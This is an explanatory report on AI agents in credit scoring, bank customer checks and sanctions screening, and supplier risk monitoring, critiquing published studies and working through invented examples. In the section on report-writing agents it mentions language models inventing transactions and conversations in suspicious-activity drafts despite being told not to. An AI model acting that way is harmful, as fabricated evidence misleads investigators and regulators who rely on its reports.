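That comparison is a little unfair, because approving everyone can be ruinous when a default costs far more than a lost customer. A better test is whether a system approves a larger share of the good risks than of the bad ones, and the table shows both shares. For MASCA and GPT-4o, they are calculated from the published accuracy, precision (the share of approved applicants who were good risks) and recall (the share of good risks approved). Jajoo and colleagues appear to have swapped GPT-4o's precision and recall in the German test, because the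 figures fit the 200 cases only when switched back, as they are in the table. The last row shows Tiwari's scoring model and counts applicants as approved if their estimated chance of default was below 23%, the threshold Tiwari used to predict default.

| System | Test | Good risks approved | Bad risks approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | German, 200 cases | 33% | 31% |
| MASCA | German, 200 cases | 83% | 85% |
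| GPT-4o alone | Second dataset, 2,690 cases | 59% | 31% |
| MASCA | Second dataset, 2,690 cases | 68% | 39% |
| CredWise scoring model | Lending Club 2018, 56,311 cases | 66% | 35% |

In the German test, neither system could distinguish good credit risks from bad ones. GPT-4o alone approved 65 applicants and MASCA approved 168. MASCA was right more often mainly because it approved more applicants in a sample where two-thirds were good risks. Jajoo and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o alone approved applicants too readily, but their figures are reversed, and the corrected figures show that it refused them too readily.

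Both systems showed some skill on the second dataset. The gap between the two shares was about 28 percentage points for GPT-4o alone and 29 for MASCA, so the extra agents again changed how many applicants were approved much more than they improved the selection. GPT-4o and o3-mini are old models, and current ones might do considerably better, but the experiment gives little reason to think that dividing the work among more agents would cause the improvement.

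Neither study shows whether its system beats a conventional scoring model. Jajoo and colleagues compared MASCA only with other arrangements of language models. In CredWise, Tiwari used a conventional model to make the predictions: XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The agents pass questions to the right component and assemble the evidence for a reviewer, but they never change the estimated chance of default.

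The CredWise model predicts defaults only modestly well. Tiwari trained it on 1.1 million loans from 2007 to 2016 and tuned it on loans from 2017. When comparing a random defaulted loan with a random repaid loan from 2018, the model rates the defaulted one as riskier 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted chance of default and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment), was 0.127. Lower is better, and giving every applicant the 2018 default rate of 15.75% would have scored 0.133.

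Even this performance depends partly on Lending Club's own judgment, because the most influential input was the loan's interest rate, which Lending Club had set according to its view of the risk. A lender using such a model on new applications would first need another way to set the rate.

Tiwari tested the agents separately. They sent 43 of 45 requests to the right component, and the best search method ranked the right section of the lending policy first for 26 of 28 questions. All six database queries were correct. These small tests measured whether the agents fetch the right evidence. They don't show whether a reviewer who has that evidence makes better loans.

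Language models may still have an advantage where conventional scoring is weakest. Golec and AlabdulJalil cite studies in which GPT models did well at credit scoring with little data, and others in which a language model extracts information from text for XGBoost to use. A bank that lends to a few hundred manufacturers will never have the 1,500 past defaults that the old rule of thumb requires, but it has their accounts, business plans and letters. A useful experiment would compare defaults under a conventional model given only the figures and a second system given both the figures and the text, with each approving the same number of applicants.

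### Testing for bias

A lender also needs to know whether a system treats similar people differently. In principle, this is easy to test with a language model by changing only one detail of an application, such as the applicant's sex, and running it again.

Jajoo and colleagues ran MASCA on 115 credit applications from men, then again with the applicants relabelled as women. Accuracy fell from 65.2% to 58.3%, and the decision changed in 14 cases. This implies that 11 right decisions became wrong and three wrong ones became right. MASCA was also less confident when it approved applicants labelled as women.

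This is worrying, since sex should have made no difference to any of the 115. But lower accuracy doesn't mean that the system refused more women, because it could also have approved more bad risks. Some of the changes may also have been random, as a language model can give different answers to the same question. Running the unchanged applications twice would show how many decisions change by chance, but Jajoo and colleagues don't report doing this. When they removed the applicant's sex, accuracy fell further, to 51.3%. They suspect that other details gave away the applicant's sex, but those details were in the earlier runs too. It seems at least as likely that the system was sensitive to any change in the form.

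They also varied ethnicity, but the published analysis needs correcting. It compares an approval rate of 52.5% for applicants labelled Asian with 60% in the main test, although the paper gives the same two figures for accuracy. It then concludes that the ratio of 87.5% is close to the limit under the four-fifths rule. This American rule of thumb compares approvals, and treats a group's rate as a warning sign if it is below 80% of the most favoured group's.

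Figures in the paper imply that MASCA approved 153 of 200 applicants when they were labelled African or Black, compared with 168 in the main test, which used the same 200 financial records. The ratio is 91%, which passes the four-fifths rule. The paper describes a bias towards approving this group, but by its own figures the group received 15 fewer approvals than in the main test.

A conventional scoring model also needs testing for fairness, because other inputs can act as proxies for sex and ethnicity even when those are left out. Tiwari compared CredWise's results by length of employment, home ownership, loan term and whether the lender had verified the applicant's income, but warns that this isn't a formal assessment of fairness. The comparison couldn't show whether the model scores men and women alike.

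## Customer checks: identity, ownership and screening alerts

A bank has few known outcomes to test its customer checks against, because it may never discover that it accepted a money launderer. Lending decisions, by contrast, can be tested against records of defaults. For customer checks, the bank can only show a regulator that it gathered the right evidence and followed up every warning. This takes a lot of people. According to McKinsey, banks commonly assign up to 10 to 15% of their staff to customer checks and other anti-money-laundering work.

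### Opening Northgate's account

Onboarding, or accepting a new customer, has roughly five steps, which the bank repeats in a periodic refresh. Banks rarely disclose how far they automate each step, so the last column of the table is an estimate. It draws mainly on practices described by McKinsey and in KPMG's *Mind the gaps*. KPMG, which sells compliance services, interviewed 20 compliance leaders at US banks in 2026.

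| Step | What an agent does | What it hands on | Usual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Reads incorporation papers and directors' identity documents and compares them with official records | A company number, the directors' names and any mismatches | Review by exception |
| Ownership | Traces shareholdings through other companies | A chart of beneficial owners, with sources | Preparation |
| Screening | Investigates possible matches with sanctions lists, lists of political office-holders and bad press | A proposed outcome for each alert, with reasons | Recommendation |
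| Risk rating | Describes the business and supplies facts to a set of rules or a scoring model | A proposed rating of low, medium or high | Recommendation |
| Decision | Assembles the file and flags missing evidence | A file ready for approval | Preparation, or review by exception for low-risk customers |
| Periodic refresh | Repeats the searches and compares the results with the old file | A list of changes | Preparation |

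Conventional software already does much of the identity check. Language models are better suited to checking ownership, because the information may be spread across several companies' accounts and shareholder lists. Suppose the bank is looking for anyone who owns more than 25% of Northgate, directly or through other companies. One investor owns 15% of Northgate directly, and also owns 30% of a holding company that owns another 60% of Northgate.

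*investor's total share = 15% + (30% × 60%) = 33%*

An agent that reads only Northgate's own shareholder list will find a 15% stake and leave the investor off the chart. Screening covers only the names that earlier steps supply, so the bank never screens the investor and would miss any sanctions, even if its screening were flawless.

The risk rating determines how deeply the bank checks Northgate and how soon it checks again. Rules or a scoring model usually calculate the rating, but an agent may write some of the input. McKinsey describes a large bank that used generative AI to draft statements of what a customer does and why it wants an account. If the draft omits Northgate's sales to a high-risk country, the rules will produce a low rating even when applied correctly.

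A bank could then let its system open accounts for low-risk companies with no unresolved alerts and send the others to a compliance officer. However, a new EU rule will require meaningful human intervention in decisions to accept or refuse customers. Once an account is open, the bank might repeat the checks every year for a high-risk customer and every five years for a low-risk one. An agent could repeat them whenever the company register changes, which would matter if Northgate's owners sold the company a month after opening the account.

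### Why banks start with false positives

Screening creates so much work because banks deliberately set their matching software to flag loose matches. Missing a sanctioned customer can bring a large penalty, while a false positive takes up an analyst's time and delays the customer. Nie, Liu and Wang (2025) report in *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* that traditional rule-based systems often have false positive rates above 95%.

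Most of these alerts are easy to settle. If Northgate's investor shares a name with a sanctioned general, the investor's date of birth and nationality will usually rule out a match. An agent can look up the same few facts each time, compare them and record its reason. It doesn't have to judge whether Northgate would be a good customer, and the bank can easily count the hours saved.

Suppose screening raises 5,048 alerts in a month, of which 48 are real matches. An agent clears 4,501 of the alerts and leaves the other 547 to analysts.

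| | Real matches | False positives | All alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening raises | 48 | 5,000 | 5,048 |
| Agent clears | 1 | 4,500 | 4,501 |
| Analysts review | 47 | 500 | 547 |

At ten minutes an alert, the analysts' work falls from 841 hours to 91. Almost 9% of the alerts they see are now real, compared with 1% before, which may make it easier to concentrate. The agent's accuracy also looks superb:

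*correct clearances = 4,500 ÷ 4,501 = 99.98%*

But a program that cleared every alert without looking would be right 99.05% of the time, and it would lose all 48 real matches. The bank needs to know what share of the real matches the agent loses:

*real matches lost = 1 ÷ 48 = 2.1%*

Whether 2.1% is acceptable depends partly on how many the analysts used to miss. If they missed three of the 48 when they had 5,048 alerts to read, and now miss one of the remaining 47, the total missed falls from three to two. If they still miss three, the total rises to four.

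The bank is unlikely to find the lost match by checking a random sample of the agent's clearances. A sample of 100 has about a 2% chance of including it, and a sample of 1,000 has a 22% chance. McKinsey recommends checking quality by sampling, which can reveal common mistakes with little work but will usually miss rare ones. Planting known matches among the alerts would work better. If the bank plants 300 and the agent escalates them all, the bank can be about 95% confident that the agent misses fewer than 1% of matches of that kind.

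"False positive rate" can also mean either the share of alerts that are false or the share of non-matching customers who set off an alert. Suppose the 5,048 alerts came from screening 200,000 customers, with no more than one alert each. Then 99% of the alerts were false, but only 2.5% of non-matching customers set one off. Nie and colleagues cite a machine-learning system with false positives below 3%, compared with more than 95% under rules. A single system could produce both figures if each used a different definition, so they show an enormous improvement only if both are shares of the same total.

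KPMG says agents are eliminating 80 to 90% of false-positive sanctions alerts, about the same share as in the example, but it gives no figure for the real matches missed. It also says regulators won't accept AI as the final actor when a bank closes a case. Both claims can be true if an analyst confirms each clearance the agent proposes. The automation share is then zero, and the bank saves time only because the analyst reads faster. Both can also be true if the agent clears simple alerts before anyone opens a case. In the example, the agent would then decide 89% of the alerts alone.

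A financial crime specialist at a large bank, interviewed by KPMG, said that a computer "cannot be the last actor on an audit log". The specialist was talking about decisions on reporting suspicious activity to the authorities. These are far more serious than dismissing an alert about a customer who only shares a name with a general, so the remark doesn't settle who may clear simple alerts.

### Better matching, fewer alerts

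A bank can also reduce false positives by matching names better. Traditional "fuzzy" matching measures how similar two pieces of text are, for example by counting the character changes needed to turn one into the other. Turning "NPC International" into "NVC International", which is probably a different company, takes one change, but turning it into "N.P.C. Int'l", which is probably the same company, takes about a dozen.

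In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Federal Reserve Board researchers Allen and Hatfield (2025) tested whether language models match names and addresses better than fuzzy methods. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from US sanctions lists and paired each with an identical copy, a plausible variant of the same name or address, a deceptively similar but different one, and an unrelated one, for a total of 2,756 pairs. Eight language models from four developers and several fuzzy methods scored each pair from 0 to 100. The researchers counted scores above a threshold as matches and tried thresholds from 80 to 95.

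The four larger models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best fuzzy method and found 11% more of the real matches. The smaller models cut false positives by 80% and found as many real matches as the larger ones. The comparison was fair in one important respect, because the best fuzzy method used text with common abbreviations standardised, such as "ltd" for "limited", and software that chose among several similarity measures. Against the average fuzzy method on the original text, the models found 40% more real matches. Much of that advantage therefore came from handling abbreviations, which a simple program can also do.

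The test was easier than real screening in other ways. Half the pairs were matches, whereas very few of the pairs a bank compares are. The names and addresses came from ten countries whose main languages all use the Roman alphabet, and the test left out people's names. Allen and Hatfield point out that Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi are the most common original languages on the US lists, and names from these languages can have many English spellings. The results are encouraging for screening a British bracket-maker's corporate shareholders, but they don't show how well a model would recognise a sanctioned Russian individual.

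Even a perfect name match doesn't prove identity, so an analyst or agent would still have to look up a registration number or date of birth.

Speed is another obstacle. The larger language models took an average of 180 seconds for 400 comparisons, while the fuzzy methods took about 0.007 seconds. At the larger models' rate, comparing one customer with 10,000 names, one after another, would take 75 minutes.

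Allen and Hatfield therefore combined the methods. Their program first accepts exact matches, then calculates a fuzzy score for the remaining pairs. It treats scores below 45 as non-matches and scores above 98 as matches, and sends only the uncertain pairs to a language model. This cut the average time for the larger models by 45%, to 99 seconds, with almost no loss of accuracy. A wait of a few minutes can be acceptable when onboarding a customer but is often too long for a payment. The researchers chose the two limits from their own test results, so a bank would have to set its own and test them on new names.

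### What banks have put into use

JPMorgan set one of the most ambitious targets for onboarding, aiming to cut a process that used to take up to five days to less than a minute. According to WatersTechnology's *How banks are utilizing new AI forms in their KYC process*, the bank planned to have a new system in production by the end of April 2026, in which agents would "orchestrate the onboarding of clients".

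That compares the slowest of the old cases with a target for the new ones, and some of the five days may have been spent waiting for documents. Still, nobody can study an ownership chart and approve a file in under a minute, so unless the target excludes final approval, JPMorgan must have intended the system to accept at least some clients without a person judging the case.

It is unclear whether the system went live on time. The July article *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) describes JPMorgan's agents for investing and its plans for corporate treasury work, but not the onboarding system. The Asian Banker reports that JPMorgan's commercial and investment bank has roughly 400 AI projects, including some for KYC and anti-money laundering, but that count doesn't show how many are in use.

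Goldman Sachs began working with Anthropic earlier in 2026 to automate client vetting, onboarding and trade accounting, according to Almazora. In May, Anthropic released a KYC screening agent as part of a set of products for financial firms. Executives at ING and Standard Chartered have explained how they hope to use agents for KYC, WatersTechnology reports. These examples show strong interest, but none includes a count of customers an agent has checked or accepted.

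McKinsey describes a more modest system that has got further, a generative AI tool that an unnamed bank put into production to extract information from KYC documents. The bank broke the work into more than 50 policy questions and 300 smaller tasks, and more than 50 analysts tried the tool in a four-week pilot. The tool prepares material for the analysts, who still make the judgments.

The banks KPMG interviewed are also gradually adding AI to their existing compliance systems instead of replacing them, partly because sharing customer data with an outside supplier requires long internal reviews. Many will buy tools for less sensitive tasks but feel they have to build the logic for high-risk decisions themselves. They normally run a new system alongside the old one before relying on it. Running both is slow, but it's a good way to find out which real matches an agent would have cleared.

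### Agents that investigate and write reports

When an alert is more than a name match, an analyst looks into the customer's connections and payments. The bank may then have to send the authorities a suspicious activity report, which describes who did what, when and how. Researchers have built agents for both tasks.

Nie and colleagues built an investigator agent that answers analysts' questions from a graph of customers, accounts, transactions and alerts. It uses GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and calls 12 tools through MCP, including one that retrieves a customer's profile and one that looks for groups of customers who share addresses or phone numbers. Real KYC records are confidential, so the researchers invented about 10,000 customers and tested the agent on 200 questions at five levels of difficulty.

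The table shows two of the scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. Faithfulness measures whether the retrieved evidence supports the answer, and recall measures how much of the relevant evidence the agent retrieved.

| Type of question | Faithfulness | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Simple facts, such as country of residence | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Direct links, such as a shared address | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Links through several accounts or people | 0.83 | 0.46 |
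| Changes in behaviour over time | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| Written assessments of risk | 0.87 | 0.65 |

On the harder questions, the agent's answers mostly matched the evidence it had found, but it had often found less than half of what it needed. An analyst who asks which customers have an indirect link to a sanctioned company could get a list of correct names that omits half the customers who belong on it, and checking the cited sources wouldn't reveal the omissions. On questions about transactions, recall was only 0.08, which is a serious weakness in a tool for investigating money laundering. A current model would probably do better, but a bank would still need to test for missing evidence as well as false statements.

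*Exploring the In-Context Learning Capabilities of LLMs for Money Laundering Detection* (2025) tests a related approach. A program extracts the accounts and payments surrounding one transaction, and a language model, given a few examples, judges how suspicious they look and explains why. The data here was also artificial, taken from a public IBM dataset that simulates common laundering patterns. Real launderers have reason to avoid patterns that banks already know.

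In *Co-Investigator AI*, Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025) first had models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 draft the written report directly from case data. The models wrote good drafts for simple cases. In complicated cases, they invented transactions and conversations even when told not to add anything, and checking the drafts took as much time as the models had saved.

The researchers then divided the work among several components. One hides sensitive details before the data reaches an outside model, and another identifies the likely type of crime. A planning agent calls on specialist agents for areas such as payment volumes or unusual locations. A writing agent produces the draft, and a checking agent compares its amounts, dates and names with the original data before an investigator edits it.

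Six experienced investigators from a financial technology company rated the drafts on a scale from 1 to 5, giving averages of 3.52 for completeness and 3.06 for efficiency. Naik and colleagues divided these scores by five and concluded that the drafts were 70% complete on average and saved investigators around 61% of their time. Nobody timed the work, and the same conversion would turn the lowest possible efficiency rating into a 20% saving. The efficiency score is almost exactly in the middle of the scale, so the investigators apparently found the drafts moderately useful.

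Axelsen, Licht and Damsgaard (2025) went furthest towards automating the whole process in *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance*. They spent eight weeks building a prototype with a Danish start-up that covers onboarding, monitoring, investigation and reporting. They tested it on 816,227 sales of gaming-related digital collectibles from the marketplace OpenSea. Fixed rules scored the sales and raised more than three million alerts. Agents investigated alerts and drafted reports. One draft described two accounts that had repeatedly traded the same kind of item back and forth at around $60 to $65, below the level that triggers identity checks.

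The researchers walked through cases with compliance specialists, who found the reports useful. The researchers didn't measure how many suspicious trades the system missed, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested it in a large working operation.

Axelsen and colleagues' estimate of the savings suggests that little time might remain for human review. They imagine a gaming company with 450,000 alerts a year. At two hours each, these would take 900,000 hours, or more than 480 full-time staff. They suggest that with agents, a team of six to eight could oversee the work. Eight people working the same hours would have two minutes per alert, enough to study a small share properly or glance at all of them, but not to judge each case. The estimate also exaggerates the original workload, because the two-hour benchmark applies to cases that end in a report, and most alerts don't.

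The researchers consider it unrealistic for now to replace human oversight entirely. They also question whether more reports of suspicious activity would do much good. Danish firms filed over 80,000 in 2023, and fewer than half received any follow-up. An agent that drafts reports faster could add to the backlog unless the bank also uses it to decide which suspicions are worth reporting.

### Starling's incomplete sanctions list

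Agents can investigate only the alerts that the screening software raises. In October 2024, the FCA fined Starling Bank, a British online bank, almost £29 million for failings in its controls against financial crime. Starling had discovered in January 2023 that its automated screening system had been checking customers against only a fraction of the UK sanctions list since 2017. A wider internal review found further weaknesses, and the bank reported several possible sanctions breaches to the authorities. The fine was also for opening more than 54,000 accounts for high-risk customers after Starling had agreed not to accept new high-risk customers.

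The FCA's account describes an automated screening system and doesn't attribute the failure to AI. An agent that clears alerts wouldn't have prevented it, because the missing names never raised alerts. Suppose the 48 real matches in the earlier example came from a system that had loaded only a tenth of the list, and the full list would have produced 480. The bank might worry about the one match its agent wrongly cleared and not notice the 432 that never raised an alert.

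Such a fault can last for years because it makes screening appear to work well. Analysts get fewer alerts and clear them on time, and a check of their decisions finds nothing wrong. Managers at a bank that has just introduced an agent expect analysts to have less to do, so they may be even slower to suspect a fault.

Two simple checks would expose this kind of gap, and neither needs a language model. A program can do a daily comparison of the number of names in the screening system with the number on the official list. The bank can also submit test customers with names from every part of the list and confirm that each raises an alert.

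## Suppliers: scoring, monitoring and acting on risk

The carmaker considering Northgate's bid has to run some of the same checks as the bank, because it can't lawfully pay a sanctioned company either. Even if Northgate's owners are honest, the company could fail to supply brackets because it runs out of money, loses its workshop to a flood or depends on a steel mill that shuts down. The carmaker has to watch for these problems for as long as it buys from Northgate.

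### What goes into the assessment

Moody's, which sells company data and risk ratings, sorts supplier risks into seven types: financial, geopolitical, operational, sustainability, regulatory, cyber and reputational. The carmaker has to turn these types into questions it can answer. The table shows some typical questions, with invented findings for Northgate.

| Subject | Question | Main evidence | Northgate |
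|---|---|---|---|
| Finances | Will it survive the contract? | Accounts, payment record | Small profit |
| Ownership | Who controls it? | Company register | One investor holds 33% |
| Sanctions | Is it lawful to pay it? | Official lists | No match |
| Legal disputes | Could a lawsuit ruin it? | Court records | One settled judgment for £2,000 |
| Location | Could a flood, war or strike stop deliveries? | Hazard maps, news | Workshop flooded last year |
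| Labour and environment | Does it mistreat workers or pollute? | Questionnaire, inspections | Its own answers only |
| Dependence on others | What if one of its suppliers fails? | Questionnaire, shipping records | One source of steel |

The evidence is strongest where someone other than Northgate keeps the record. Unless the carmaker sends an inspector, it has only Northgate's own account of how Northgate treats its workers.

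### Turning the findings into a score

The carmaker can buy part of the score. Dun & Bradstreet sells a Supplier Evaluation Risk Rating, which rates from 1 to 9 (worst) how likely a company is to cease operations or seek relief from its creditors within 12 months. A statistical model produces the rating from facts such as finances, payment history, lawsuits, industry and region. The rating doesn't measure product quality, such as whether Northgate's brackets fit.

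Buyers then combine these ratings with their own criteria. SAP's *Proactively identify vendor financial stress to mitigate supply chain disruption* describes scorecards that buyers can configure using D&B's ratings. Suppose the carmaker scores Northgate's risk out of 100 in four categories: 30 for finances, 50 for location, 10 for labour and environment, and 80 for dependence on others. Finances count for 40% of the total and each other category for 20%.

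*risk score = (0.4 × 30) + (0.2 × 50) + (0.2 × 10) + (0.2 × 80) = 40*

If the carmaker treats anything below 45 as low risk, Northgate passes. A second carmaker that swaps the weights on finances and dependence would get 50 from the same findings and rate Northgate medium risk. A sanctions match should trigger a fixed rule instead of adding points, so that good results elsewhere can't offset it.

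The US Defense Department's Supplier Performance Risk System (SPRS) scores suppliers using ten factors and three years of data, then ranks them into five colour groups, from blue (best) to red (worst), according to SPRS's *Supplier Risk*. Because the colours depend on rank, a supplier can drop a colour without getting any worse if its competitors improve.

Ranking may suit language models better than scoring does. In *AutoMARS*, Quan, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system in which separate agents assess a location's exposure to disasters, environmental problems, transport accidents and social conditions. A managing agent combines their findings, and another checks its reasoning. The system compares locations instead of scoring each one because small variations in a model's output can shift an absolute score. According to Compliance Week's *ECI-CW TPRM 2026* (2026), panelists at a November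 summit similarly warned that AI's randomness and bias can undermine checks on suppliers. However, a ranking can't show whether even the safest location is safe enough.

### What agents do, and which steps they take alone

Much of the work consists of collecting documents and answers from suppliers. Resilinc's *Disruption Agent Solution Brief* advertises an agent that tracks suppliers' responses and sends automated reminders. Portend AI's *Agentic Third-Party Risk Management (TPRM)* describes agents that gather evidence from independent sources, because suppliers' own answers are incomplete. If Northgate says it has never paid a pollution fine and a public register lists one, an agent can find the contradiction, but it can't find forced overtime that nobody has recorded.

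Agents can also read the news for trouble further up the supply chain. AlMahri, Xu and Brintrup (2026), in *Automating Supply Chain Disruption Monitoring via an Agentic AI Approach*, cite research finding that more than a third of disruptions begin beyond tier 1, a company's direct suppliers. They built a system of seven agents that extracts the affected companies or places from a news report, finds them in a map of a carmaker's suppliers and their suppliers, and traces which direct suppliers are exposed. Ordinary code calculates the risk scores. The system then proposes a response, such as another source for the part.

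AlMahri and colleagues tested it on 30 scenarios they had written for three carmakers. Its F1 scores on the main tasks ranged from 0.962 to 0.991. F1 combines precision and recall in one figure:

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

A system that lists 50 exposed suppliers, 48 of them correctly, and misses two others would score 0.96 on all three measures. Each analysis took 3.83 minutes on average, compared with the days analysts typically take, and cost about 8 cents, so a carmaker could investigate a thousand news events for $84. False alarms would probably be more common with real news than in a test built around disruptions, because most real news stories affect none of a carmaker's suppliers.

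The system also needs a map of the lower-tier suppliers, and companies often don't have one. Defense Daily reports that the Pentagon has more than 200,000 suppliers and that those in the lower tiers remain largely hidden from it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the department's efforts to collect this information without requiring it in contracts "have not been successful". An agent can piece together some links from press releases and shipping records, but it can't read a contract that Northgate keeps private.

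*Detecting Early Warning Signals by Tracing Supply Chain Disruptions* (2026) proposes a way to pass warnings down a supply chain without any company disclosing its full list of suppliers. Each company runs its own agent, which shares a minimum of information with the next tier. The researchers tested the idea in a simulated supply chain. In practice, suppliers would have to agree to take part, and those that are struggling have good reason to refuse.

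Agents generally collect evidence, send reminders and raise warnings without asking anyone, while people usually decide what happens to the supplier. In AlMahri and colleagues' design, a manager can approve, revise or override each recommendation before it takes effect. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists checking the system's interpretation as the typical human role in identifying supplier risks. This division makes sense because an unnecessary reminder takes Northgate a minute to handle, while an unnecessary hold on orders could cost it a month's wages. The burden of an unnecessary audit falls between the two. A firm can still automate a hold with a simple rule, such as blocking payments after a sanctions match.

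Agents have more freedom in bargaining. Trumpler and colleagues note that Walmart uses agents from Pactum AI to automate negotiations with many of its smaller suppliers. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that agents are already closing deals, and that companies are still working out how much authority to give them. A buyer can limit the damage from a bad negotiation by setting a maximum price and order size beforehand, but it is harder to write a limit that prevents an agent from dropping a good supplier for a bad reason.

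More autonomy doesn't necessarily bring better results. Trumpler and colleagues measured agents' autonomy in the beer distribution game, a standard simulation in which companies along a supply chain order stock from one another. Autonomy was only weakly linked to costs. Companies near the start of the chain did better with more autonomous agents, and those near the customer did worse.

### D&B Ask Procurement

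D&B Ask Procurement, which Dun & Bradstreet built with IBM and launched in November 2024, works as a chat assistant, although IBM (2024) announced that it had "advanced reasoning capabilities and autonomous decision making". A buyer at the carmaker could ask which bracket suppliers have the weakest finances, and the assistant would query D&B's records, along with the carmaker's own spending and order history if the carmaker had connected them.

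Dun & Bradstreet lists its main functions as answering questions about suppliers, writing risk summaries, comparing companies and identifying suppliers for the buyer to contact. These functions prepare or, at most, recommend decisions. The "autonomous" decisions may be about which data to look up. None of the functions puts a supplier on hold or awards a contract, so a company that used them all would still have an automation share of zero.

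IBM's *Minimizing business risk and supplier evaluation with AI* estimates that the assistant reduces the time for procurement tasks by 10 to 20%. The launch announcement had promised to take manual analysis "from hours to seconds". Both could be true, since a buyer who spends six hours of a 40-hour week on such analysis would save about 15% of the week if the assistant reduced that to almost nothing. But the estimate comes from a case study about a pilot, and IBM gives no error rate with it.

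An error rate matters here because the buyer may never open the records behind a summary. S&P Global (2026) sells a similar assistant for credit research and warns users that its responses may be inaccurate. Dun & Bradstreet's *D&B Ask Procurement* describes the product as an add-on to the company's supplier risk software, which lets a buyer who has time check an answer against the underlying data.

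### A buyer's own account

The US Defense Logistics Agency, which buys parts and supplies for the armed forces, uses AI models to look for suppliers of counterfeit, substandard or overpriced items. Roberts (2025), the agency's chief information officer, reports in *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Illuminate Supply Chain Risk* that the models had analysed 43,000 vendors and identified more than 19,000 as potentially high risk. The models appear to be scoring models, not language-model agents.

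In one case, information from the models led to an investigation, and a supplier pleaded guilty to providing Turkish-made parts for US weapons after certifying that they were American. One success can't show how accurate the models are. They flagged 44% of all vendors, so a random selection of the same size would have had a 44% chance of including that supplier.

Roberts doesn't report how many of the 19,000 turned out to be bad suppliers, or how many bad suppliers the models missed. If 1,000 of the 43,000 vendors were bad and the models flagged all of them, about 95% of the flags would be false. The true figure could be much lower, since overpricing may be common, but the agency hasn't published it. None of the other buyer or vendor accounts cited in this section gives an error rate from real use either.

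The agency's procurement rules reduce the harm a false flag can do. *Business Decision Analytics (BDA) dashboard*, the rule covering the tool that displays the results, makes using the dashboard optional. Contracting officers, who award the contracts, must not decide whether a supplier is fit for one based on the dashboard alone. The dashboard combines data from D&B and government systems, and if it conflicts with an original source, the source prevails. But officers must report suspect suppliers to the agency's fraud lawyers for possible inclusion on a watch list, so a flag can affect a supplier beyond a single purchase.

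### Rare failures and late outcomes

Buyers publish little about how accurate their supplier warnings are, perhaps partly because they don't know. A carmaker with 1,000 suppliers might see ten fail in a year. If its system had warned about six of them, it would seem to catch 60% of failures, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 26% to 88%. If a lender with 10,000 loans had 500 defaults and had rated 300 of those borrowers as risky, its estimate would also be 60%, but the interval would be only 56% to 64%. The carmaker would need 50 years to see 500 failures, and by then its suppliers and software would have changed.

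The outcomes are also harder to interpret than a lender's, because the carmaker acts on its warnings. If an agent warns that Northgate is short of cash and the carmaker pays Northgate's invoices early, the supplier may survive because of the warning, which will then look like a false alarm in the records. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, but it can test its scores on the loans it made.

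If the carmaker drops Northgate instead, it no longer sees Northgate's deliveries and has little reason to follow how the company does. It could check the company register a year later at almost no cost. But even if Northgate had become insolvent, that wouldn't prove the warning right, because losing the carmaker's orders might have caused the insolvency.

D&B is better placed to test its rating because it can compare its predictions with failures across millions of companies, most of which no single customer could put out of business. Insolvency risk is therefore the easiest part of a supplier score to test. There is far less evidence on whether an agent's warnings about strikes, pollution or a lower-tier supplier are right, which is partly why researchers test such systems on invented cases.

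AlMahri and colleagues also applied their system to the outbreak of war between Russia and Ukraine in 2022. That is a more realistic test, but the training data of a later language model probably includes accounts of the war's effects on supply chains. A fairer test would be to run the system silently for a year, store each warning with its date, and compare the warnings with what happened to every supplier, including those the carmaker dropped for other reasons. Several carmakers could pool their results to get enough supplier failures for the comparison.

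### A supplier marked down by mistake

Suppose D&B's file on Northgate contains a large unpaid court judgment that belongs to another company with a similar name. Northgate's rating worsens from 4 to 8, the carmaker's agent proposes giving the contract to another supplier, and a manager agrees. Northgate receives the same rejection message it would have received if its price had been too high.

Northgate can see its D&B rating only by buying a credit report, which it would do only if it suspected a problem. Anyone else can buy the report too, so the steel merchant may cut Northgate's credit limit because of the same mistake. Fewer orders and less credit then weaken the company's finances, which makes the rating more accurate.

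Dun & Bradstreet lets companies submit updates to their files for free. They can also submit trade references, which are records of how they have paid suppliers, but Dun & Bradstreet may not accept them. Northgate can't control other inputs, such as the record of its industry and region. Correcting the file also won't show Northgate how the carmaker weighted the rating or what the carmaker's agent found in the news. Northgate has little legal help either, because most rules on automated decisions protect people, not companies.

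Suppliers to the US military have better protection. SPRS shows a vendor each negative delivery or quality record 14 days before it counts towards the vendor's score, and the vendor can challenge it then or later. *Subpart 204.76*, part of the Defense Department's procurement rules, requires contracting officers to consider the supplier's risk score but lets them decide how much weight to give it. They may not count the lack of a score for or against a company, which protects new suppliers that have no record yet.

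A losing bidder can also challenge an award when the buyer skips a required step. National Law Review describes two cases in which GAO upheld protests because the buyer hadn't analysed price risk as the rules required. The carmaker has no such duty to Northgate, but it could copy the 14-day preview for any warning that might make a supplier lose its contract. Northgate would need only a few minutes to point out that the judgment concerns another company.

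## How much is automated according to surveys and company disclosures

The Bank of England and the FCA published their latest survey of AI in British finance on 26 October 2026. DIGIT reports that 80% of the firms that answered detailed questions about agents had deployed some, and another 14% planned to within a year. Only 2% had deployed agents with broad autonomy.

### What British firms told their regulators

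The survey received responses from 196 firms, including banks, insurers and investment firms, but only 105 completed the full version with the questions about agents. The 80% is therefore about 84 firms, and the 2% is two firms. DIGIT gives figures for four levels of autonomy.

| What the agents do | Share of the 105 firms | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% | 84 |
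| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% | 2 |

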